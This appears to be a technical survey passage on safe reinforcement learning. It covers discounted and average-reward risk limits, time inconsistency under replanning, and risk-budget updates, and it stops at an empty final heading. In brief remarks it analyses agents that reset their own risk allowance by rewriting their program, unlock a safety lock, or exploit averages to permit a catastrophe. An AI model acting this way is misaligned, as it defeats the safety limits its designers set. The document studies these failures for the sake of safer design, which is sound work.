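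### When discounting safety is reasonable

A constant discount on safety is correct if the random stop is real and doesn't depend on the agent. If a machine's owner has a 10% chance of closing the plant after each step, all three plans in the earlier table have a true breakdown risk of 5%. The designer should then base the safety discount factor on the closure rate, not on what makes training easiest.

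For a mission of known length, a discounted limit can be a good approximation if the discount factor $\gamma_c$ is close enough to 1. The bound $d/\gamma_c^T$ gives the highest true risk that a discounted limit of $d = 5\%$ allows over $T = 1{,}000$ steps. The last column gives the number of exact updates that guarantee a tenfold reduction in error.

| Safety discount factor | Highest risk over 1,000 steps | Updates needed |
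|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100% | 230 |
| 0.999 | 13.6% | 2,302 |
| 0.9999 | 5.5% | 23,025 |

Each extra nine in the discount factor makes learning about ten times slower. At 0.9999 the discounted limit is nearly as good as an undiscounted one for this mission, but at 0.99 it offers no protection near the end. Discounting is also less of a problem when harm quickly follows the action that causes it, as when a robot falls within ten steps of losing its balance, provided the agent can't gain by postponing the action itself.

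Discounting can even help when the agent has to reach safety rather than avoid failure. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) train a backup policy to return a robot to a small region where a simple controller is known to keep it safe. Discounting the value of arrival favors earlier arrival, as the designer intends. The discount affects only the backup policy's training. While the robot operates, a separate layer permits only actions after which the backup policy can still return to the safe region in time, which it checks by simulating the backup policy without discounting.

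If the mission has a fixed length, the designer may not need to discount. In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) learn undiscounted safety values by working backwards from the final step, where the value is the current margin. They divide the mission into windows of time, train a network for the last window, then freeze it and use it as the starting point for the window before. This prevents errors from building up, without needing a discount factor. They applied the method to problems with up to 80 state variables and to a physical model racing car. Because it needs a final step, it can't be applied directly to a machine that will run indefinitely.

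## What happens when the agent replans

So far the agent has made one plan at the start and followed it. Many real controllers replan at every step. They compute a plan from the current state, take its first action, observe the result and plan again, which lets them correct prediction errors. Replanning does no harm when the agent maximises a single reward with a constant discount factor, but it can make a safety limit completely ineffective.

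It helps to separate three agents:

- The committed agent solves the problem at the start and keeps to that plan.
- The restarting agent solves the same problem afresh at each step, as though the run had just begun, and takes the first action of each new plan.
- The foresighted agent also judges afresh at each step, but it predicts what it will choose later and picks the best action given those choices.

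*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines all three for agents whose discount weights change. *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (2015) describes the foresighted agent as looking for a plan from which none of its future selves would want to deviate. A "self" is the agent at one step.

The committed and restarting agents differ when the agent's preferences are time-inconsistent, meaning that it later stops preferring its original plan even though nothing unexpected has happened. A constant discount factor prevents this for a single reward because, as *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) explains, the relative importance of two future dates stays the same as the agent approaches them. With a factor of 0.9, a reward at step 11 is worth 0.9 times as much as one at step 10, whether the agent compares them at step 0 or step 10.

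### A fresh allowance at every step

Take the two-speed machine with its 5% limit on lifetime risk. The best plan begins with five Fast steps. The restarting agent runs Fast once, finds the machine still working and solves the problem again with a full 5% allowance. The new plan also begins with five Fast steps, so the agent runs Fast again. It never intends to take more than 5% risk, but it never reaches the Slow part of any plan either. The chance that the machine has broken passes 5% on the sixth step, and after 100 steps it is

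$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 63.4\%.$$

The restarting agent earns a discounted reward of 9.17, compared with 6.86 for the committed agent, so a designer who watches only the reward will see an improvement.

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Planning on a (Risk) Budget*, found the same fault in methods for self-driving vehicles. Suppose a mission lasts $T$ steps with a total risk limit of $\alpha$, and the vehicle plans $N$ steps ahead. A limit of $\alpha N/T$ on each plan averages $\alpha/T$ per step, but all of a plan's risk can fall on its first step, which is the only one the vehicle carries out before replanning. Over the mission, the risks can then add up to $\alpha N$, which is $N$ times the limit.

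On the two-speed machine, a 5% limit over 100 steps gives each 20-step plan an allowance of 1%, enough for one Fast step. An impatient agent puts that step first in its plan. Because it replans after every step with a new 1% allowance, it runs Fast on all 100 steps.

When the horizon is short, a plan can also respect its limit up to the horizon but lead to a state from which no later plan can respect it (Ayton and Williams, 2018, *Vulcan*). To avoid this, the agent needs an estimate of the risk beyond the horizon.

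### Updating the limit after a survived risk

Suppose the current limit is $\delta$ and the agent takes an action with risk $h$. It survives with probability $1-h$ and then faces some further risk $\delta'$. The total risk is $h+(1-h)\delta'$, and setting this equal to $\delta$ gives the new limit:

$$\delta'=\frac{\delta-h}{1-h}.$$

After one Fast step, the limit falls from 5% to 4.04%. Further Fast steps reduce it to 3.07%, 2.09%, 1.10% and 0.10%. The agent can then run Fast on the sixth step with probability 0.104, which reduces the limit to zero. An agent that replans with the updated limit therefore reproduces the committed agent's plan exactly. The formula comes from a recursion that *Dual Formulation for Chance Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path* (2023) proves for autonomous vehicles. The risk from a state is the immediate risk, plus the average risk from the next state multiplied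 by the chance of surviving the current state.

The new limit is slightly above 4% because the remaining risk applies only to the 99% of runs in which the machine survived. Subtraction is more cautious. It gives limits of 4%, 3%, 2%, 1% and 0%, which allow exactly five Fast steps and a lifetime risk of 4.90%. Huang and colleagues use subtraction and also require that an emergency stop always fit within the remaining risk budget. If no plan fits, the vehicle stops. In two simulated driving experiments, their method was safer and less cautious than strong alternatives, and they also ran it on a heavy truck.

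When an action can lead to several states, the agent may give each state a different allowance, as long as the average is right. *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints* (Wang and Gros, 2021) proves that under a fixed plan, the average remaining probability of safety stays the same if failed runs count as zero. On the machine, 99% of runs survive one Fast step, and those runs then have a 95.96% chance of staying safe. Multiplying the two gives the original 95%.

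Wang and Gros turn this into a rule for replanning. The new plan must be at least as safe, from the agent's current state, as continuing with the old plan. The old plan always meets this requirement, so the agent always has a permitted plan. They also let each new plan be slightly less safe than the last, by a factor chosen so that the whole mission still meets its limit.

The comparison with the old plan matters because chance can raise or lower the remaining risk. In the lottery of Omidi and colleagues, "always try" has a 10% risk and "always wait" has none, and the lottery's average risk equals the 9% limit. If the agent draws again at every step, it keeps trying until it leaves the starting state, so its risk is 10%. If it remembers drawing "always try" but checks the plan against the original 9% limit, it rejects a plan that was permitted when it made the draw.

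A separate limit for every step would remove the need for memory, but the limit may have to be very strict. Wang and Gros show that guaranteeing 95% safety over 100 steps this way can require 99.95% safety at each step. One Fast step leaves the machine broken with probability 1%, so the agent could never run Fast under that limit.

### Limits that depend on what might have happened

The machine's allowance shrinks because the agent uses it. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (Haviv, 1996) shows that a limit can also tighten because of an event that could have happened but did not. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) works through the example.

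The agent starts with a 50% chance of entering a region where it earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states, and a 50% chance of reaching a fork. At the fork, the agent chooses between a region that pays \$10 per step and one that pays \$20 per step but puts it in bad states 10% of the time. The expected long-run share of time in bad states must not exceed 12.5%.

For an agent planning from the start, choosing \$20 would give an expected share of $0.5\,(0.2+0.1)=15\%$, so it must plan to choose \$10. But an agent that begins at the fork may choose \$20, since 10% is within the limit. This violates Bellman's principle, the rule that an optimal policy remains optimal from every state it reaches. The example has no discounting, so time inconsistency can occur without unequal discount factors.

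Chong and colleagues restore the principle by changing the limit at the fork. The new limit $d$ must satisfy $0.5\times0.2+0.5\,d=0.125$, so it is 5%, and the agent has to behave more cautiously because of a region it did not enter.

The correction can also go the other way. In another of their examples, an agent may spend at most 30% of its time broke, on average, and has a tiny chance of winning a lottery. Winning is so unlikely that what the agent does afterwards barely affects the expected share of time it spends broke. If the chance is below 1/11, the best plan is to squander the winnings. Similarly, a 5% limit on lifetime risk would let an agent accept certain catastrophe in a situation that arises with probability 4%, if it took no other risk.

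Haviv prefers a limit that every individual run must satisfy. This stops the agent from squandering its winnings, but no policy can meet the limit in the example with the fork, because half of all runs spend 20% of their time in bad states. Chong and colleagues propose applying the limit only to what the agent's decisions can affect. The agent then chooses \$20 whether it plans from the start or from the fork, but the overall share of time in bad states is 15%.

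They also discuss Alexander Shapiro's principle, from his work on planning under uncertainty, that decisions should not depend on scenarios the agent already knows cannot happen. This seems reasonable at the fork, but on the two-speed machine it would defeat the lifetime limit. Once the machine has survived to step 4, a breakdown at step 3 can no longer happen. If the agent ignores that possibility, it gets its full 5% allowance back and becomes the restarting agent. A lifetime limit works only if the agent keeps counting the risks it took earlier, even when they did not lead to a breakdown.

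Giving reward and safety the same discount factor does not solve the problem. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) note in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* that the best constrained policy still often depends on where the run starts, so there may be no policy that is best from every state. On the machine with both factors at 0.9 and a 5% cap on discounted risk, several plans tie for best. If the restarting agent always picks the plan that takes its risks early, it runs Fast forever and reaches a discounted risk of 9.2%. If it picks the stationary plan, which runs Fast with probability 0.524, it stays within the cap because each new plan matches the last.

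### Discount weights that survive replanning

Lattimore and Hutter work out exactly which discount weights are time-consistent for a single reward. Let $d_t^k$ be the weight that the agent at step $k$ gives to a reward at step $t$. The weights are consistent in every environment if and only if

$$d_t^k=\alpha_k\,d_t^1\quad\text{for all } t\ge k,$$

where $\alpha_k$ is a number that does not depend on $t$. The agent may rescale all future weights together, but it can't change their ratios. If the weights depend only on the length of the delay, a constant discount factor is the only possibility, as Robert Strotz showed in 1955.

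Weights tied to dates offer more freedom. For example, an agent that counts every reward equally until a fixed retirement date is consistent. An agent that always looks a fixed number of steps ahead is inconsistent, and Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which it earns nothing. The agent can collect a single reward, worth 1/2 immediately, 2/3 a step later, 3/4 a step after that, and so on. It considers only the current step and the next, so it always prefers to wait for the slightly larger reward and never collects. With a constant discount factor of 0.9, the agent would collect 3/4 on the third step.

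Lattimore and Hutter bound the loss from inconsistency by the total change in the weights from one step to the next, so small inconsistencies, such as rounding errors in a discount factor, do little damage.

Other researchers keep the weights consistent by letting the policy depend on time. *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Allen, 2025) allows a different discount rate at each step, and its optimal policy is a sequence of rules, one for each step. If the rates depend only on the date, they pass Lattimore and Hutter's test, because the ratio between the weights on two dates is the same whichever earlier date the agent plans from.

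In *Decoupling Time and Risk*, Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) treat general discount functions, including hyperbolic ones. A stationary policy can't reflect a discount rate that changes with time, so they add the elapsed time to the state. They also add a running record of past rewards, which the agent needs because their objectives can include risk aversion. With both, the agent can evaluate its original objective from any later step. For endless runs, they approximate the best policy by following the general discount function up to some step and then switching to a stationary policy with a constant discount factor.

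These results concern a single stream of rewards. On the two-speed machine, the constant discount factors for reward and safety each pass the test separately, but their combination fails if the agent restarts discounting when it replans. The original plan uses an exchange rate between reward and safety that rises with time, while an agent that restarts uses the initial rate at every step.

### Work and play

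*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) studies this combination. In its example, an agent can work or play at each step. Playing gives a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, because its pleasure is mostly immediate. Working gives a reward of 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two discounted sums.

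| Plan | Value at the start |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play once and then work. A restarting agent plays on the first step and faces the same choice on the second, so it plays again. It plays forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

### Pitis's impossibility theorem

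Pitis then asks whether a better way of combining the objectives would avoid this. He sets four requirements for the combined preference:

- Rational choice under uncertainty. The agent can rank its options without going round in circles. Mixing two options with the same chance of a third does not reverse their ranking, and a small enough change in probability does not reverse a strict preference. These are the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and an agent that satisfies them maximises the expected value of some score.
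- Dynamic consistency. The agent ranks tomorrow's options today in the same way as it will rank them tomorrow.
- Pareto indifference. If two options are equally good by every separate objective, they are equally good overall.
- Generality. The method must work for any set of objectives, whatever their discount factors, and every objective must be able to affect the result.

He proves that no preference based only on the current state and the future policy can meet all four. The theorem assumes only that the agent has three policies, none of which is a random mixture of the other two.

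The proof compares two ways of writing the same quantity. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, the first and third requirements imply that the combined value is a sum with fixed weights, $w_1V_1+w_2V_2$, apart from a constant. Take two possible futures that follow the same action today. Let $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ be the differences between their values from tomorrow on, under each objective. Discounting each objective separately gives the left side of this equation, while dynamic consistency requires a single overall factor $\gamma$, as on the right:

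$$w_1\gamma_1\Delta_1+w_2\gamma_2\Delta_2=\gamma\,(w_1\Delta_1+w_2\Delta_2).$$

We can choose futures that are equally good by the first objective but not by the second, so that $\Delta_1=0$. The equation then gives $\gamma_2=\gamma$. Reversing the roles of the objectives gives $\gamma_1=\gamma$. The two discount factors must therefore be equal, which contradicts the requirement that the method work for any pair of discount factors.

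### Storing the exchange rate in memory

Pitis escapes the theorem by letting the weights depend on the past. After each step, the agent updates the weight of every objective:

$$w_i\;\leftarrow\; w_i\,\frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma}.$$

The weight of one objective relative to another therefore changes by the ratio of their discount factors. The overall factor $\gamma$ rescales all the weights equally, so it doesn't affect the choice between actions at a given point. Pitis leaves open how to set $\gamma$.

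In the example, both weights start at 1. With $\gamma=1$, after one step the weight on play is 0.5 and the weight on work is 0.9. Playing on the second step is worth 0.25 and working 0.27, so the agent works. The gap widens from there, and the agent keeps working however often it replans.

The agent needs to store one number for each objective and can discard the rest of its history. On the two-speed machine, the stored number is the weight on risk, measured in units of reward, which starts at 26.9 and rises to 29.9 and then 33.2. An agent with constant discount factors could compute this weight from the elapsed time. Pitis also allows factors that depend on the state and action, in which case elapsed time is not enough.

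Under a hard limit, the agent still needs to store its remaining risk allowance. On the sixth step, the penalty for risk makes Fast and Slow equally good, so an agent that knows only the penalty might choose Fast with certainty and exceed the limit.

### The first moment as a dictator

Pitis's main objection to his own remedy is that the stored weights make the agent consistent by letting its preferences at the first step decide everything that follows. This may suit a single owner with settled aims, but it is hard to defend if the agent serves several generations of users. On the two-speed machine, the first users get every Fast step, and all later users get only Slow steps.

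According to Pitis, including later generations in the objective does not solve this. If every generation has positive weight and limited utility, some finite number of early generations still determines the outcome. Choosing the best stationary policy avoids favouring any generation, but it makes the agent work forever. Playing for one step first would raise the first self's value from 3.00 to 3.20 without making later selves worse off.

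He proposes two compromises. The simpler is N-step commitment, in which the agent resets its weights every $N$ steps. The self at the start of each block controls the next $N$ steps, and discounting makes it care little about later steps. In the example, the agent plays once in every block. The first self gets 3.04 with 10-step blocks and 3.19 with 30-step blocks, close to the maximum of 3.20.

The other is historical discounting, in which old preferences fade gradually. Let $y_i$ be the stored weight of an objective and $w_i$ its fresh weight. The update is

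$$y_i\;\leftarrow\;\eta\,y_i\,\frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma}+(1-\eta)\,w_i,$$

where $\eta$ is between 0 and 1. At $\eta=1$ the agent keeps its original plan, and at $\eta=0$ it starts afresh each time. In the example with $\gamma=0.9$, the agent plays once and then works forever if $\eta$ is above 0.9. Between 0.6 and 0.9, it plays for a few more steps before settling down to work. At lower values it never stops playing.

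Pitis also tests historical discounting on an agent whose tastes change so that it values playing once every ten steps. At $\eta=1$, the first self gets 3.200 but the agent never adapts. At $\eta=0.98$, the agent plays once, works for 50 steps and then plays every ten steps, and the first self still gets 3.198. At $\eta=0.5$, the agent adapts after three steps, but the first self gets only 2.932.

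Both compromises weaken a lifetime safety limit. If the machine's agent resets its allowance every 100 steps and uses it up each time, the chance of a breakdown within 1,000 steps is $1-0.95^{10}\approx40\%$. With historical discounting at $\eta=0.98$, the agent never requires more than about 160 units of reward per unit of risk, whereas the committed agent requires more than that after about 17 steps. Fast earns 45.5 per unit of risk, so this machine would stay on Slow. But an agent that kept receiving offers worth more than 160 per unit of risk would accept every one, and a catastrophe would eventually be certain.

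A designer who wants to treat generations fairly can instead divide a single allowance among them. Ten generations with a limit of 0.51% each would together stay within 5%.

### When the agent gains by binding its later self

An agent that expects to abandon its plan may give up some reward to stop itself. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, the agent's first self can take a sure outcome that it values at 8, or leave the choice to its second self. The second self chooses between outcomes that the first self values at 9 and 5, and its discount weights lead it to choose the one valued at 5. An agent that commits to its first plan gets 9. An agent that replans without foreseeing the change aims for 9 and gets 5. An agent that foresees the change takes 8, and would give up as much as 1 unit of value to bind its later self to the better plan.

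The restarting agent would give up nothing to bind itself to its plan, because it already expects to follow that plan. A time-inconsistent agent therefore has a reason to bind itself only if it can predict its later choices.

If every later self receives a fresh 5% allowance and runs Fast, the two-speed machine is certain to break whatever the agent does now, so foresight does not help. The selves also cannot agree on a plan that ignores past actions, because any plan within the limit must leave almost no risk after some late step, and the self at that step could add one more Fast step without exceeding its allowance.

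We can measure the gain from binding by replacing the limit with a penalty of 26.9 for a breakdown at any time. If each self applies this penalty afresh, running Fast is always best for it, because the extra reward of 0.5 exceeds the expected loss of future reward (at most 0.083) plus the expected penalty (at most 0.269). The table gives the value of each outcome to the first self, assuming for the last two examples that later selves ignore past actions.

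| Example | Committed | Restarting | Foresighted | Gain from binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattimore and Hutter's example | 9 | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| Work and play | 3.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.20 |
| Two-speed machine with a penalty | 5.51 | −17.7 | −17.7 | 23.2 |

In the work and play example, foresight fails because playing gains 0.2 today and has no effect on what later selves can do. The selves could do better by basing their choices on what earlier selves did. Suppose each self from the second step on works if every self since the second step has worked, and plays otherwise. As long as none of them has played, each gets 3.00 from working and 1.00 from playing, so it works. The first self can play once and still get 3.20. But this depends on the run having no known end. If it has one, the last self will play, so the self before it has no reason to work, and the same reasoning applies to every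 earlier self.

*Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent* (2008) treats such planning as a game between successive decision-makers. Lattimore and Hutter prove that, under fairly general conditions, the game has at least one equilibrium, a plan from which no decision-maker gains by deviating alone. It may have several. In their example of the agent that looks only two steps ahead, the agent collects the reward on odd steps in one equilibrium and on even steps in another. They see this ambiguity as another reason to use time-consistent weights.

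A physical lock on the machine leaves the same ambiguity. Suppose any self can permanently disable Fast without penalty. Locking at once is worth 5 to that self, while locking after five more Fast steps is worth 5.51. A self that expects a successor to lock the machine within 12 steps therefore prefers to wait. In equilibrium, every thirteenth self would lock the machine if it were still unlocked, but the objective doesn't determine which self is the first of these.

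The lock also has to hold when the agent later replans. If the restarting agent finds the machine locked, it will accept a penalty of up to 0.51 to unlock it, because it expects to run Fast for five steps and then stop, but it will actually run Fast until the machine breaks. A foresighted agent will leave the machine locked unless it can lock it again afterwards.

An agent that stores its remaining risk allowance gains nothing by locking in its plan, because its later selves will agree with it. It also has no reason to reset the allowance, as long as it counts the risk it would take after a reset against its current limit. A foresighted agent that doesn't store its allowance has a reason to start doing so, if it can change its own program. But it would set the allowance to the full 5%, whatever risks it had already taken.

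## Removing discounting altogether: average reward under constraints

On the two-speed machine, replanning goes wrong because the agent discounts later rewards but not later breakdowns. Designers can remove the mismatch by discounting neither. The agent then maximises its long-run average reward while keeping its long-run average safety cost within a limit $d$.

With a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, the agent scores $r_t-\lambda c_t$ at every step, so reward and safety always trade off at the same rate. The agent also gains nothing by postponing compliance, since early reward has no weight in a long-run average. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) point out in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* that using average reward also removes the need to choose a discount factor or a final step.

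### A linear program over long-run frequencies

An average is most useful when the agent can recover from its failures, so suppose the two-speed machine can be repaired. A broken machine returns to service with probability 0.1 at each step, so a repair takes ten steps on average. Each step it spends broken has a safety cost of 1, and the constraint is that it be broken at most 5% of the time in the long run.

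Instead of searching through policies, we can search through the long-run frequencies they produce. Let $x(s,a)$ be the share of all steps on which the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$. Agarwal, Bai and Aggarwal (2021), in *Regret Guarantees for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Long-Term Average Constraints*, use this linear program:

$$\begin{aligned}\max_{x\ge 0}\quad & \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,x(s,a)\\ \text{subject to}\quad & \sum_a x(s',a)=\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,x(s,a)\ \text{ for every } s',\\ & \sum_{s,a}x(s,a)=1,\qquad \sum_{s,a}c(s,a)\,x(s,a)\le d.\end{aligned}$$

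The condition for each $s'$ requires the agent to enter $s'$ as often as it leaves it. The best policy then chooses action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $x(s,a)/\sum_b x(s,b)$.

Let $x_S$, $x_F$ and $x_B$ be the fractions of steps on which the machine runs Slow, runs Fast and is broken. It breaks on a fraction $0.01\,x_F$ of all steps and returns to service on a fraction $0.1\,x_B$. These must be equal, so $x_B=0.1\,x_F$. The limit $x_B\le0.05$ then allows $x_F=0.5$, which leaves $x_S=0.45$. The average reward is $0.5\times0.45+0.5=0.725$, compared with 0.5 for always running Slow and 0.909 for always running Fast. When the machine is working, the agent runs Fast with probability $0.5/0.95\approx0.526$.

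The multiplier is 4.5, so raising the limit by one percentage point would add 0.045 to the average reward. An agent that re-solves this program at every step finds the same policy each time, even while the machine is broken, because the starting state does not affect the long-run frequencies.

### Which states the agent can reach

That last property depends on the problem. Researchers classify decision processes by which states can be reached from which others, and most average-reward theorems assume one of the classes below.

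| Class | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ergodic | Under every stationary policy, the agent keeps returning to every state, without a fixed rhythm | The repairable machine, if Slow steps can also break it |
| Unichain | Every non-random stationary policy ends up in one group of states, wherever it starts | The repairable machine with a safe Slow speed |
| Communicating | Some policy leads from any state to any other | The same machine, if the agent may leave it unrepaired |
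| Weakly communicating | As above, except for states that every policy eventually leaves for good | The same machine with a one-off start-up phase |
| Multichain | Nothing | The machine that nobody can repair |

If repairs are optional, an agent that always runs Slow and never repairs leaves the machine in its starting condition. The outcome then depends on that condition, so the problem isn't unichain. It is still communicating, because the agent can get from either condition to the other. Every ergodic problem is unichain, and every unichain problem is weakly communicating.

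### A problem with no best stationary policy

Stationary policies can produce every set of frequencies that the linear program allows in a unichain problem, but in a weakly communicating problem they may be unable to produce some of them, including the best. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (Yu, Baek and Lee, 2026) demonstrates this failure with an example adapted from Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2005).

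An agent can stay in either of two rooms or move between them. Each step it stays in the first room counts as safe but earns no reward. Each step it stays in the second earns a reward of 1 but doesn't count as safe. Moving between rooms takes one step, which earns nothing and doesn't count as safe. At least half of all steps must be safe.

The linear program's answer is to spend half the time staying in each room and none of it moving, for an average reward of 0.5. No stationary policy can do this. If it moves back and forth, it wastes a fixed share of its steps, and if it never leaves one of the rooms, it eventually spends all its time in a single room. Suppose the agent leaves the first room with probability $\varepsilon$ per step and the second with probability $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$. Exactly half its steps are then safe, and its average reward is

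$$\frac12-\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon},$$

which is 0.490 for $\varepsilon=0.01$ and 0.499 for $\varepsilon=0.001$. It approaches 0.5 as $\varepsilon$ shrinks but never reaches it.

A policy that changes with time can reach 0.5 by staying one step in each room, then two, then three, and so on, so that the share of steps spent moving approaches zero. Both methods satisfy the average limit, but they improve the reward by making the unsafe stretches longer. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, such a stretch lasts about 1,000 steps, and under the time-dependent policy its length has no upper bound.

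Yu and colleagues prove strong duality for weakly communicating problems, meaning that with the right Lagrange multiplier, the highest combined score equals the highest reward that permitted stationary policies can approach. Earlier work had proved this only under stronger assumptions such as unichain. The proof uses the fact that stationary policies can produce every corner and the whole interior of the set of frequencies, missing only some points on its boundary. In the two-room example, the right multiplier is 1, which makes staying in either room equally good. Whether strong duality holds for stationary policies in multichain problems is unclear.

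### How much data the agent needs

The linear program requires the transition probabilities, which an agent usually has to estimate. Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, work out how many samples it needs from a simulator that can try any action in any state. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and a permitted error of $\varepsilon$, the numbers are, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

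$$\frac{SA(B+H)}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ if the policy may exceed the limit by } \varepsilon,\qquad \frac{SA(B+H)}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}\ \text{ if it may not.}$$

Here $B$ bounds the expected time before a policy settles into the states it will keep visiting. $H$ bounds how much the starting state can change the total reward or cost, after subtracting the long-run average from each step. The safety margin $\zeta$ is how far inside the limit the safest policy can stay. The upper bounds also assume a condition on the variance of future rewards and costs.

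On the repairable machine, always running Slow reduces the share of broken time to zero, so the margin is 0.05. Exact compliance therefore needs about $1/0.05^2=400$ times as many samples as approximate compliance. $B$ and $H$ are both 10, the average length of a repair. If repairs averaged a million steps, both would be a million, and the agent would need 100,000 times as many samples.

The diameter, a closely related quantity, is the expected number of steps the fastest policy takes between the two states that are hardest to travel between. Wei and colleagues construct a family of weakly communicating problems in which $H$ grows in proportion to the diameter, and prove that no algorithm can avoid the factor $H/\zeta^2$ on these problems. A slow return from failure therefore makes a problem harder to learn as well as more costly.

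Their algorithm returns a lottery over non-random policies. The agent draws one policy at the start and follows it forever. For the repairable machine, choosing always Fast with probability 0.55 and always Slow otherwise meets the 5% limit on average and earns the optimal 0.725. But the 55% of machines that run always Fast would be broken 9.1% of the time. An owner with one machine may not accept a limit that holds only on average over the lottery.

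The algorithm also discounts internally. With a permitted error of 0.01 and exact compliance, its formula gives a discount factor of about 0.9999998 for this machine. Discounting is harmless here because the algorithm sets the factor close enough to 1 for the required accuracy.

Without a simulator, the agent has to learn while it acts. Researchers then measure regret, the total reward it loses over $T$ steps compared with the best permitted stationary policy, and violation, the total safety cost above the limit. For problems with a particular linear structure, Yu, Baek and Lee lowered the best growth rate of both among computationally practical methods from $T^{3/4}$ to $T^{2/3}$. Later in 2026, Yu, Bae and Lee achieved $\sqrt T$ for problems with finitely many states and no special structure, which is the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring constants, the average violation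 per step falls to 0.01 after 100 million steps at the rate $T^{3/4}$, after a million at $T^{2/3}$ and after 10,000 at $\sqrt T$.

The improvement comes from state augmentation, in which Yu and colleagues add the running total of violations to the state. The penalty for another violation grows in proportion to this total, up to a cap, and the penalty rule never changes. Earlier methods instead adjusted a multiplier during learning, so the combined reward kept changing while the agent was trying to learn its value. In simulations of 32,000 steps, averaged over ten runs, the new method's regret and violation both grew more slowly than the number of steps, while the violations of two rival methods grew in proportion to it.

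These guarantees have three weaknesses when used for safety. The violation total is a net figure, so a long safe stretch can offset a burst of harm. The algorithm needs bounds on how much the starting state matters. The proof also assumes that an optimal stationary policy exists, but the two-room example shows that one may not exist.

Agnihotri, Jain and Luo had earlier published a practical method for neural networks in *ACPO* (2024). They argue that discounting the safety cost leads algorithms towards policies that are safe only in the short term. They adapted Constrained Policy Optimization, whose guarantee on each policy update contains the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ and so becomes useless as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Their replacement guarantee assumes an ergodic problem and depends on how quickly the starting state stops affecting the process. In one simulated task, a robot that gathers objects,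 ACPO achieved 52.5% more average reward than Constrained Policy Optimization with a discount factor of 0.999, without more violations. In two tasks with many more state variables, ACPO exceeded the limit more often. Each test measured averages over 1,000 steps, so the results give little evidence about harm that takes longer to appear.

### What an average misses when failure is permanent

An agent that maximises average reward always runs the original two-speed machine, which nobody can repair, on Slow, even without a safety limit. A few Fast steps add nothing to the average, but each carries a 1% chance of losing 0.5 per step forever. At a discount factor of 0.9, an agent without a limit would always run it on Fast, so removing discounting protects this machine better.

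The protection depends on the agent losing its future reward in the catastrophe. Suppose a chemical plant can release a toxic cloud once and then earn 0.51 per step forever instead of 0.50. The harm happens once, so its long-run average is zero, however many people it injures. A limit on average harm therefore permits the release, and an agent maximising average reward would choose it. A penalty doesn't help, because any finite penalty for a single event also averages to zero. With a discount factor of 0.9, the extra reward would total only 0.1, so a penalty of more than 0.1 would prevent an immediate release.

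The designer could assign a cost to every step after the release, as with the leaking machine, so that the limit on average cost caps the probability of a release. But the designer must then identify in advance which events are permanent.

If some risk of a breakdown is unavoidable, a careful agent and a reckless one get the same average reward. Even with a one-in-a-million chance of breaking at each step, the machine is certain to break eventually, so its average reward is zero under every policy, whether it lasts a hundred steps or a million.

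Many of the learning results also rely on assumptions that rule out permanent failure, so they don't cover an agent that can cause an irreversible catastrophe. In an ergodic or weakly communicating problem, no mistake permanently lowers the average reward the agent can achieve, so it can try unfamiliar actions freely. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, objects that the real world isn't ergodic, since losing an arm is irreversible.

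### Bias and Blackwell optimality

Finer criteria also count what happens before the long run. The bias of a policy adds up the differences between its rewards and their long-run average $\rho$:

$$h(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}(r_t-\rho)\;\Big|\;s_0=s\Big].$$

If the sum keeps oscillating, the definition uses the average of its partial sums. A bias-optimal agent picks the policy with the highest bias among those with the best average reward.

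For the machine with the unavoidable hazard, $\rho$ is zero, so the bias is the expected total reward before the breakdown. The bias is about 500,000 for always running Slow and about 100 for always running Fast, so it distinguishes two policies with the same average reward.

If the original machine incurs a cost of 1 when it breaks and nothing at any other time, its average cost is zero, and the bias of that cost is the probability that it ever breaks. A lifetime risk limit is therefore a limit on the bias, which the average cost does not include.

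Another refinement, Blackwell optimality, requires a policy to be optimal for every discount factor above some threshold below 1. In 1962 David Blackwell proved that every finite problem without constraints has such a policy. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) explains that the range of discount factors splits into finitely many intervals, each with its own optimal stationary policy. Without a safety limit, the original machine has two such intervals. Always Fast is best below about 0.990 and always Slow is best above it, so always Slow is Blackwell optimal.

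Every Blackwell-optimal policy also has the best long-run average reward, as *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) notes. But a policy can have the best average without being Blackwell optimal. For example, an agent could switch the machine off for a million steps and then run it Slow forever without lowering its average reward.

The theorem can fail when the agent must plan for the worst case over a range of transition probabilities. *Beyond discounted returns* (2023) gives an example in which the best action changes infinitely often as the discount factor approaches 1, so no policy is Blackwell optimal. This matters for safety because designers rarely know the exact probability of a failure.

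### Constrained problems as the discount factor approaches 1

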